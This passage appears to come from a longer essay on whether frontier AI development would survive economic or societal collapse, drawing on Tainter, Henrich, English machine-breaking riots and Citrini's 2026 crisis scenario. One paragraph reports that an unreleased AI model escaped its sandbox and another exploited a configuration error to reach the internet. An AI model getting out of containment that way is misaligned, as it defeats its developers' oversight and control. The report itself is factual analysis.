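Frontier AI depends on an unusually complex society. People can train AI systems only because many thousands of others do specialised jobs, including making the chips. If a collapse eliminates specialised jobs, frontier AI progress should stop early on.

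However, this conclusion follows partly from Tainter's definition of collapse as a loss of complexity. In Hammond's scenario, the America of 2045 has lost most of its public administration, but its private companies are more specialised than ever. By Tainter's definition, that would be as much a transfer of complexity as a loss of it. His theory supports the claim that frontier progress would stop in a general collapse, but it doesn't establish whether AI would cause a general collapse or only a failure of government.

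Tainter also thought that a society could postpone collapse by finding a new source of energy or making a series of useful inventions. Anyone who expects AI to rescue a struggling economy is relying on this, which works only if invention itself doesn't have diminishing returns.

### More research for each step

Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, used American patent records to test whether invention would stay as productive as it had recently been, as many economists and politicians assume. Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky, in *Productivity of Invention*, concluded from patent data that this assumption may be unwarranted. Patents are a rough measure because a patent on a minor feature counts as much as one on a major invention.

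Wider economic evidence supports the same conclusion. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises the economist Robert Gordon's suspicion that the rapid growth between 1870 and 1970 was a unique episode. American productivity growth has been much slower since the 1970s, apart from a rise between 1996 and 2004 that Gordon attributes to the internet.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured returns to research more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat the rate of progress in a field as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Engineers had doubled the density of computer chips about every two years for decades, but Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has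 to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

Falling research productivity would compound the loss of researchers in a shrinking society. If a country lost half its researchers over 13 years while the productivity of the rest halved as usual, technology would progress at a quarter of its former speed, even if the country's laboratories and government remained intact. The rate of progress in a protected enclave would also halve every 13 years if its staff never grew, even if the enclave remained secure.

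Bloom and colleagues' result implies that progress would slow rather than stop, though, because their equation sets no minimum number of researchers needed for progress. A society in decline also need not cut every field equally. A government or a rich company could move the remaining physicists and programmers into AI, and AI systems might do some of the research themselves. The result therefore gives good reason to expect slower progress overall during a long decline, but much less reason to expect slower progress in AI if governments and companies still want to fund it.

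### Henrich's model of how skills disappear

A society could stop making discoveries and still keep the knowledge it has, but it could also lose some of that knowledge. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model in which a group can lose a useful skill simply because too few people are learning it.

He imagines N people with different levels of skill at a task, such as making fishing nets. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the next round, everyone tries to copy the new best person.

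The number α measures how far the most common result of copying falls short of the teacher's skill, and β measures how widely the results vary. Tasks that are hard to learn by watching have a large α. A large β helps the group because it gives a better chance that somebody becomes more skilled than the teacher.

Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In a group of N people, the best person's expected skill is then above the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners who copy that person lose α, but the long upper tail gives back a little on average, equal to βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

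Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

If the result is positive, the group gets better at the task. If it is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the critical population, below which the group cannot maintain the skill:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

This threshold depends only on the ratio of α to β. For a ratio of 7, the critical population is exp(6.423), or about 616 people, and for a ratio of 9 it is exp(8.423), or about 4,550. Raising the ratio by one multiplies the critical population by about 2.7.

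| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 8,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +4.6β | +2.3β |
| 7 | 616 | +2.6β | +0.3β |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.6β | −1.7β |
| 11 | 33,600 | −1.4β | −3.7β |

If a group shrinks from 8,000 learners to 800, it therefore keeps improving at easy tasks but gets worse at a harder one that it used to manage. The group may still keep a simpler version of the harder skill that it can pass on reliably, such as making plain spears instead of barbed ones.

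Henrich also considered learners who mostly copy their parents and sometimes copy the most skilled person. This slows change in either direction but does not alter the critical population size.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanian technology was so simple. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising water cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any known society of the time. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

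The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once had more technology. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanish from the record at around the same time, although the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Meanwhile, Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer. Henrich's model accounts for this combination because, in the model, a drop in population leads to the decline of skills that are hard to learn but not of easy ones.

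Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children, assumed that men and women learned different tasks, and arrived at 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. He didn't measure α or β for any actual tool, but hoped that later experiments would. A ratio of α to β of 9 for bone tools would fit his explanation very well, but nobody knows whether it is right.

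His best supporting evidence comes from Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh as Tasmania's. The people there made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

### Tests and criticism

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory in 2013. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one over 15 rounds of a computer game. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that designs improved more often in the larger groups, whose members copied whatever worked best.

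Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and found that larger groups did worse. Derex's team published a reply, and the experiment remains in dispute. Other experiments have given mixed results. In one, people maintained their image-editing skills better when they could watch several teachers, but in another, seeing more examples of paper planes did not help people build planes that flew further. In any case, an afternoon's game with a group of 16 students is a weak test of a theory about thousands of people over many generations.

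Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the Tasmanian story. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that if everyone did so, or if everyone copied the most common practice, group size would make no reliable difference. They add that learners can make up for a lack of brilliant teachers by practising more. They also deny that the Tasmanians suffered the kind of loss that Henrich describes. They say bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make.

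Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies that had compared population size with at least one other explanation of why some societies have more complex tools than others. They found eight, and only two supported an effect of population size.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, and a census of one group may miss most of them. They add that Henrich's original equations already covered learning from parents, and that the threshold returns if learners copy the most successful person even occasionally. The point about the equations is a good answer to the mathematical criticism. But the broader definition of population makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can always say that a researcher who found no effect of population counted the wrong people.

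Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, offer a counter-example that is harder to dismiss. The Angmaksalik Inuit of eastern Greenland made a harpoon with 33 parts, although Read and Andersson estimate that they had contact with no more people than the Tasmanians did. Read and Andersson also argue that small groups have enough talent. A band of 500 should have about ten people in the top 2 per cent of skill, which they think is enough to make any hunter-gatherer tool.

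They prefer the hypothesis that people build complicated tools where a failed hunt would be dangerous, as in places with a short growing season. In their analysis, the length of the growing season and how often a group moves camp explain about 96 per cent of the variation in tool complexity, and Tasmania fits the pattern. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the analysis leaves out two groups as outliers and fits separate lines to two clusters of nine. But the harpoon by itself shows that a small population can maintain a very complicated tool when it badly needs one.

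### What survives of the theory for modern technology

Critics have the stronger case about hunter-gatherers, so Henrich's formula is not a sound way to calculate how many engineers a country needs. Modern engineers also have exact copies, which the Tasmanians lacked. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that α and β are both zero, and average skill then neither falls nor rises. Similarly, copying a stored blueprint or a trained AI system makes it neither worse nor better, and somebody still has to know how to use it.

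Population seems to matter more in societies that produce food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger groups had more tools and more complicated tools. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation may explain such results. A large village can support a full-time blacksmith, who gets better at the work because he does nothing else.

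Read and Andersson similarly concede that a technology needs a large population when many separate tasks have to be done before anyone can use it, from obtaining materials to distributing the product. An economy that makes computer chips has such technologies, although Read and Andersson say that small hunter-gatherer societies do not.

The strongest reason to think that frontier progress needs a working society is the division of labour, which both Henrich's critics and Tainter recognise. This reason doesn't depend on whether large groups produce more gifted individuals. A breakdown in the division of labour can also halt production much faster than a society forgets its skills. Bone tools took thousands of years to disappear from Tasmania, whereas a factory can stop the week a supplier of one essential part closes.

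### Whether an enclave can draw on the rest of the world

A supporter of continued progress can accept all of this and reply that AI development needs a large society somewhere, but not necessarily around the laboratory. Henrich's theory supports this reply, because his N counts everyone from whom a group can learn, including outsiders. He credits the Fuegians' richer technology partly to their northern neighbours. A few thousand engineers in a guarded compound could read research from every continent, hire foreign graduates and buy foreign machines. Their effective population would be enormous even if the country around them had collapsed.

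Contact may also help populations create new technology as well as prevent losses. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate populations develop their own innovations, and migration lets them combine these into new ones. A well-connected enclave could gain more from the outside world than its size would suggest.

This reply is convincing when one country fails and the others carry on, but much weaker if the breakdown is worldwide, as in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm". The enclave would then have only what it had stored, which could include every scientific paper already written but not later research or the next generation of recruits.

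Protecting an enclave can also isolate it. A government that guards a laboratory against spies, thieves and rioters will usually restrict who may visit, what the staff may publish and whom they may hire. The secret race with China in the Windows on Theory essay would impose all of these limits. The staff can still read what others publish, so secrecy need not stop progress. But if rival enclaves all stop publishing, each has to repeat the others' work, and its effective population shrinks even without any deaths.

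Even an open border would not help if too few people outside still practised the relevant skills. A chip designer cannot learn the work from farmers, however many there are. The number of people with these skills could shrink while the total population stayed the same, if universities closed or companies stopped hiring beginners.

An enclave can learn from outsiders without being able to get goods from them. Engineers who know how a chip-making machine works still cannot use one that nobody will sell or ship to them. Contact through a computer network meets the condition in Henrich's model, but it does not replace the miners, factory workers and sailors that the division of labour depends on. How long an enclave could last therefore depends mostly on how many of those people it needs and whether it could pay, protect or replace them.

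## The view that people would stop or redirect AI before or during a breakdown

Other people could force developers to stop even if the developers had all the chips and engineers they needed. Hammond asks who would stop the engineers of Solano County, but nobody in his scenario tries very hard. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people are unlikely to accept so much disruption quietly. He works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences and draws more on sociology and the history of technology than on AI research.

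### The missing opposition

Jedlička mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He thinks both improve on stories of a sudden AI takeover because they account for economics, politics and culture. But he objects that in both, AI progress continues without interruption while the public looks on.

Both accounts rely on feedback, in which the results of a process affect the process itself. Jedlička objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, lost jobs reduce tax revenue, and a poorer government then does less for people who lose their jobs. He wants them to include feedback that reduces the danger too, since lost jobs might also cause protests that lead to restrictions on AI, which would reduce job losses. Kasirzadeh's story includes riots, but they come after the power grids fail and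 only add to the chaos.

He blames this omission on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He concedes that determinism is useful for identifying physical limits, such as how much energy AI systems need.

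Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that protest loses much of its force once governments no longer need people's labour, and Jedlička notes that they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain any revolution. However, this answer applies only late in the process. While AI companies still need staff, customers and building permits, opponents can withhold some of these. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether serious opposition would form before people lost that leverage.

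### How a reaction could change AI's course

Jedlička's first mechanism is interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening, and their actions can have large effects even if those beliefs are wrong. If customers wrongly believe their bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, he says it matters less whether AI caused a company's layoffs than whether the public blames AI for them. Voters may decide that AI is to blame for young workers' troubles long before economists settle the question.

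Beliefs have political effects when people organise around them. Jedlička's example is Marx, whose analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and gave their opponents something to organise against. He imagines a similar split over AI. "AI-loyalists" would include employees of AI companies, suppliers, and others whose living depends on the industry's growth. Their opponents would be people who had lost jobs or control over their lives. He mentions early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. He adds that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. But he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

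Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call lock-in. An Act of Parliament in 1846 settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. In the United States, where more than twenty incompatible widths were in use, the Union's victory in the Civil War did much to settle the same question. Jedlička expects similarly lasting effects from early choices about AI, including whether companies publish their models for anyone to download. Lock-in can work against restraint as well as for it, since a government can order a company to stop training but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

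Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections, so it may absorb job losses with less conflict. China's Communist Party can control the technology and what people hear about it. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. He uses these differences to argue against a single worldwide slide into disempowerment, but they also make a worldwide halt less likely. If opponents stopped development in one country, companies elsewhere could continue. Critch's story shows how competition might then push the stricter country to relax its rules.

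His last two mechanisms are psychological. People can become attached to machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But people also tend to resist when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. An AI system that acts as tutor, carer or supervisor could provoke either response, so some users might defend AI companions as they would defend friends, while others might want to get rid of them.

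### The social singularity

In AI forecasting, a "technological singularity" is a threshold beyond which machines improve so fast that ordinary life changes completely. Jedlička thinks the social upheaval could come before the technology, whereas forecasters usually assume it would come with the technology or after it. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in how society works that people cause because they expect advanced AI, and that is powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. This definition excludes ordinary protest and slow regulators.

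Predicting superintelligence could therefore prevent it. If enough people believed that machines were about to make them powerless, they might elect a government that banned large training runs, even if no institution had failed yet, and the machines would never be built.

Jedlička doesn't claim this will happen. People might ignore the warnings, and the technology would arrive anyway. A government might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades. A revolution might target AI companies and researchers, or a counter-revolution might target those who tried to restrain them. He adds that the future could look like gradual disempowerment for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it, and that even participants rarely foresee revolutions.

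This caution makes his theory hard to test, because nearly every outcome fits it. He also defines a social singularity partly by its effect on AI, so an observer could be sure of one only after it had succeeded. He presents the paper as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, and it does that well. To judge how likely people are to stop a technology, we have to look at cases where they have tried.

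### What machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička cites two English precedents, the Luddites of 1811–1812 and the Swing rioters of the 1830s. Both groups smashed machines, and the government defeated them with force.

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* says that an emergency law of 1812 made wrecking mechanised looms punishable by death, and that the authorities hanged some sixty to seventy alleged Luddites. The usual verdict on the episode is that "the machines won" (Project Syndicate, 2014).

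The British historian Hobsbawm (1952) thought that verdict too simple. In *The machine breakers*, he argued that many machine-breakers had no particular objection to machines. Before they had strong unions, workers wrecked employers' property to bargain over pay and to stop anyone else from doing the work during a dispute. He included the East Midlands Luddites in this group because they attacked old machines as well as new ones to win concessions on wages. Jedlička's description of Luddism as a protest against power looms therefore fits only part of the movement.

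Hobsbawm found that groups resisting particular machines sometimes won for a while. Wiltshire shearmen, who finished woollen cloth, attacked mills in 1802 and delayed mechanisation there. According to a petition, Trowbridge had none of the new machines during the war, but by 1816 it was getting more every day. Fear of the weavers supposedly kept machines out of Norwich. But Hobsbawm was certain that riots could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole.

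The Swing riots are the best-measured case. They began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, or separating grain from its husks. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

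The two economists used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with the machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. This difference alone does not show that the machines caused riots, because farmers might have bought more machines, or fewer, in places that were already restless.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes therefore had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their people were. They also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, although soil had made no significant difference to unrest before then. This is strong evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

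The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method implies that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple comparison gives about 0.4. One reason for the gap is that the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the economists had found advertisements for the machines in only 36 of them.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. In a later post for the London School of Economics, Caprettini and Voth conclude that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing technology down. A government that followed this advice could prevent a revolt against AI and keep development going.

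The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet Hobsbawm judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of all, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He could not tell how much of this was due to the labourers, since many farmers had been unenthusiastic about the machines and some put them outside for the rioters to destroy.

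A farmer who gave up a threshing machine lost little, because labourers could still do the job by hand, whereas an AI developer that gave up training new models would lose its main reason to exist. The English successes also involved keeping machines out of particular places, such as Trowbridge, which is much easier than preventing anyone, anywhere, from building better ones.

Hobsbawm's account of timing also weakens the case for relying on public resistance. Employers tended to introduce machines in good times, when people could find other jobs and opposition was weak. By the time hardship returned, new workers were running the machines and the displaced hand workers could only smash them at random. In Hammond's scenario, AI likewise spreads during a boom and order breaks down years later. But in a sudden slump like the one Citrini describes, workers might organise while companies still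 depended on them.

### Opposition and pauses in 2026

The clearest political restraint on AI in 2026 came from Texas, whose governor, Greg Abbott, had previously welcomed the industry. On 3 August he ordered regulators and the state's grid operator to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid, and approvals stopped during the audits (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The operator faced requests to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

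The audit grew over time. In mid-August, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) put the number of projects at up to 300, but by November the operator had written to 465. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026), Abbott added an audit of water use on 14 September and a week later also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits.

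Part of the pause has ended. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the environmental regulator resumed its normal reviews in November, after Abbott's office told it that the grid operator had finished gathering information on community impacts. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* adds that SpaceX has already received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. Abbott tied the separate freeze on grid connections to the full audit, and the grid operator plans to report the audit's findings on 10 December.

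The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, may stop approvals again. She is a Democrat who defeated Abbott on 3 November after promising to keep projects paused until the legislature passed new laws. Opposition came from both parties, which makes it harder for companies to wait out.

The Texas pause held up new connections for at least three months. It did not shut down any data centre already running, and nothing suggests that it delayed a training run. Any effect on AI development will come later, when companies need the capacity they could not get approved in 2026, and they may avoid it by building in other states. The effect would be much larger if many states adopted similar pauses.

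The episode was not a social singularity either. Texans worried about blackouts, electricity bills, pollution and water in a drought-prone state, and they would have had much the same complaints about any industry that used as much power. Jedlička's mobilisation mechanism explains the episode well, but his main idea depends on fear of superintelligence, which played little part in it.

OpenAI paused training for a different reason. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test AI systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

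The second pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Unlike the pause in Texas, these pauses stopped frontier training, but OpenAI chose when to start and end them. They show that a developer will stop briefly when it loses control of its own models, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop because the public wanted it to.

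Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026. Other calls for restraint left the decision with the companies, since the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was not binding and the White House accord on AI is voluntary. President Trump has refused to slow AI, so companies have little reason to expect his government to require them to slow down. By November 2026, the only forced delay among these cases was in Texas, and it affected buildings that companies had not yet connected.

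### Whether anyone could stop AI after institutions fail

The most serious objection to relying on public resistance is that lawful restraint needs working institutions. Abbott could stop projects with a letter because a grid operator and several agencies carried out his orders. Even then, campaigners found in October that the environmental regulator was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. If a functioning state government had this much trouble enforcing a simple order, an overwhelmed one might be unable to enforce one at all.

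If AI flooded public offices with paperwork, voters might demand a halt just as officials became unable to impose one. But if an economic crisis left courts and police intact, officials could still enforce a ban that angry voters demanded.

However, disorder can stop a business even when no law does. The Swing rioters had no legal power over threshing machines, but a credible threat was sometimes enough to stop farmers using them. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think mine owners in north-east England could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines. If protesters burned down a data centre, investors might be just as cautious, and frightened engineers could resign.

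The English cases also suggest that a failing state would be bad for developers. Hobsbawm argues that factory owners imposed new machines on a mostly hostile public "by means of the state". In Nottinghamshire, nobody informed on a Luddite. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In 1830 some magistrates advised farmers to stop using their machines, and Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property. Without the army, the machine owners would have been in serious trouble. A collapse that removed the regulators might also remove the soldiers, leaving developers to rely on private guards.

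But disorder is a poor way to stop a particular technology. Hungry people may have more urgent targets than data centres. Eighteenth-century miners, for example, rioted mostly over the price of food. Rioters can destroy a building, but they can't destroy every copy of a published model or reach a laboratory in another country.

Conflict can also give governments a strong reason to fund AI. Jedlička himself describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, encouraged the American government to spend heavily on any science with military potential. The internet grew out of a Cold War defence project. He notes that China already funds AI research partly for military purposes, and that the American government treats AI as essential to its military strength. A government facing war or rebellion might therefore take over a threatened developer, pay its staff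 and have soldiers guard it. Frontier progress would then continue under military protection, perhaps with more money than before and no need to please customers or the public.

A government could rescue the developer only if it still had money and loyal troops. A rescue is plausible during a foreign war, or in a country where courts and regulators have decayed but the army has not. After full state failure, the government could not mount one, and a local militia might want the developer's generators more than its research.

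## Whether a shrinking economy would still pay for AI development

Even if nobody forces an AI developer to stop, it still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Customers and investors readily provide that money in a boom, but both could pull back at once in a slump. One objection to the idea that AI progress would continue during a collapse is therefore that nobody would be left to pay for it.

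The best-known answer comes from Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. The firm, which sells investment analysis, published it in February with the investor Alap Shah and called it a scenario, not a prediction. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had been warning of a white-collar recession for many months. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped cause that week's fall in share prices.

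### Citrini's scenario

In Citrini's scenario, AI agents become good enough in 2026 to replace many office workers. Companies dismiss staff, profits rise and share prices reach a record in October. But the dismissed workers were among the country's biggest spenders. One, a product manager on $180,000 a year, ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that drivers' pay falls. Citrini describes "a feedback loop with no natural brake", in which companies that sell to consumers lose sales, so they save money by buying more AI and dismissing more people.

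In the scenario described in Citrini (2026), a recession begins in 2027 and spreads to the financial system. Software companies default on loans that assumed their customers would keep renewing subscriptions. Life insurers have put savers' money into those loans, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak. Lenders have started to worry about the country's $13 trillion of mortgages. Federal tax receipts are running 12 per cent below forecast, and protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic for three weeks.

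The companies that build AI infrastructure hardly suffer. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, reports record revenue. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, runs its factories at more than 95 per cent of capacity. The largest cloud companies still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres.

In this story, courts and power stations still work and Congress is still arguing about what to do, so the crisis is economic rather than a failure of the state. The story therefore tests whether a lack of money alone would stop AI development.

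### Paying for AI out of wages

Companies usually cut spending on new equipment in a recession, but Citrini argues that they would keep buying AI because it replaces a cost they already have. In its example, a company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI changes to $70 million and $20 million. The last row below extends the example to show how far the company's budget would have to shrink to erase the increase in AI spending.

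| | Staff | AI | Total | AI share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100m | $5m | $105m | 4.8% |
| After replacing some staff | $70m | $20m | $90m | 22.2% |
| Same AI share, much smaller budget | $17.5m | $5m | $22.5m | 22.2% |

The company's total spending falls by 14 per cent while its AI spending quadruples from $5 million to $20 million. If AI kept its new share of the total, AI spending would return to $5 million only once total spending had fallen 79 per cent below its starting level.

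No modern economic crisis in a rich country has come close to that. *Modeling Ghost GDP*, a study of the same danger, estimates that American GDP would fall by between 1 and 11.5 per cent, with unemployment as high as 20 per cent in its worst case. Between 1929 and 1933, American GDP fell by about 45 per cent, not adjusted for changes in prices. A company that cut its budget by 45 per cent could still spend $5 million on AI by raising AI's share of the budget from about 5 to 9 per cent. So even a depression would not necessarily reduce what companies pay for AI.

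However, AI's share of spending can't rise for ever. AI revenue equals that share multiplied by total spending, so it can grow in a shrinking economy only while the share rises faster than total spending falls. Once companies have replaced everyone they can usefully replace, the share levels off and AI revenue shrinks at the same rate as total spending. If the company in the example then cut its budget by 10 per cent a year, its AI spending would fall from $20 million to $18 million and then to $16.2 million, taking about 13 years to get back to $5 million. But a developer that had borrowed heavily expecting rapid growth would struggle to repay its debts much sooner.

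The example also depends on AI staying expensive. Citrini's company spends an extra $15 million on AI to save $30 million in wages, so half of the savings go to AI developers and their suppliers. Elsewhere in the memo, Citrini imagines an AI agent that does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. At that price, the company could replace product managers earning a total of $30 million for about $400,000 a year. Workers would lose the same amount in wages, but the company's AI budget would rise only from $5 million to $5.4 million, and a further 7 per cent cut in total spending would wipe out that increase.

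Competition between developers would largely determine the price of AI agents. If several companies sell equally capable agents, or if anyone can download one for free, the price should fall towards the cost of running them. The money saved on wages would then go to the companies that buy AI, or to their customers through lower prices, and developers would have little to spend on training new models.

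Some customers would also go bankrupt. In Citrini's scenario, the companies most threatened by AI buy it most eagerly, and a company that quadruples its AI spending one year may not exist the next. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply to Citrini, argues that at least three things would slow the loop, the first being falling demand. Citrini is right that demand for AI can hold up for a surprisingly long time in a slump, but wrong that nothing would eventually limit it.

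### What economists said in reply

Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* separates Citrini's claim about which industries and jobs AI will disrupt from its claim about how that disruption will affect the whole economy. A wave of bankruptcies among software companies would not necessarily cause a depression.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) disputes both claims. Frank Flight, who works for the trading firm, wrote it, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight begins with the speed of change. In early 2026, surveys found that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable, and job advertisements for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year before. Later payroll data on young workers are less favourable to his argument, but they still show no displacement across the whole economy.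 Even *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, which tries hard to accept the premise, says that 10.2 per cent unemployment so soon in an AI boom would be surprising.

Flight then argues that the cost of computing would limit job losses. If companies tried to replace most office workers at once, they would need far more chips and electricity than exist, and the price of computing would rise. For some tasks, computing would then cost more than a human worker, and companies would stop replacing people. This is a good reason to doubt Citrini's timetable. But it also implies that customers would keep paying for AI at high prices, giving companies that own chips and data centres plenty of income.

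Flight's main objection is that a story in which output grows while total demand collapses "violates accounting identities". GDP, the value of what a country produces, equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI makes output rise while workers spend less, one of the other parts must rise to make up the difference.

This objection identifies a real confusion in the memo. Citrini coins the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy, although somebody must have bought that output or added it to their stocks. The accounting identity between output and spending contradicts that description, but it doesn't rule out the slump in Citrini's scenario, where real GDP falls from 2027, because output and spending fall together in a depression.

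In a related argument reported by Finviz, Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research says that production creates income, and that whoever receives it is likely to spend it. In Citrini's story, the income goes to shareholders and the owners of computing power. Flight says these people spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but still spend or invest some of it.

The result depends on how much people hold back spending and whether anybody offsets it. According to *The Convergence Problem*, Mike Konczal worked through the argument about distribution using DSGE models, which economists use to simulate how households, companies and central banks respond to a shock. In these models, automation can cause a slump if workers spend more of their income than owners do, prices adjust slowly, and the central bank does too little. A strong enough policy response can prevent the slump. The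 models therefore don't settle the argument, but they show which assumptions matter.

Flight says a lasting fall in demand would require adoption to speed up sharply, AI to replace nearly all labour, the government to do nothing, good investments to be scarce, and computing to expand without limit. That seems too demanding. A fairly deep recession could begin if AI replaced a tenth of well-paid workers and Congress took two years to react. But Flight is right that government matters. Citrini says that cutting interest rates would not make human work valuable again, which may be true, but the government could still send people money to spend. As Citrini acknowledges, the American government ran enormous deficits to do this during the pandemic.

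The "Engels' pause", which Lichtenberg also discusses, partly supports Citrini. British output per head rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated, so workers can evidently lose out for decades as technology improves. But manufacturers kept investing in machines throughout, which makes the episode better evidence for continued technological progress than for economic collapse.

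### Revenue and outside capital

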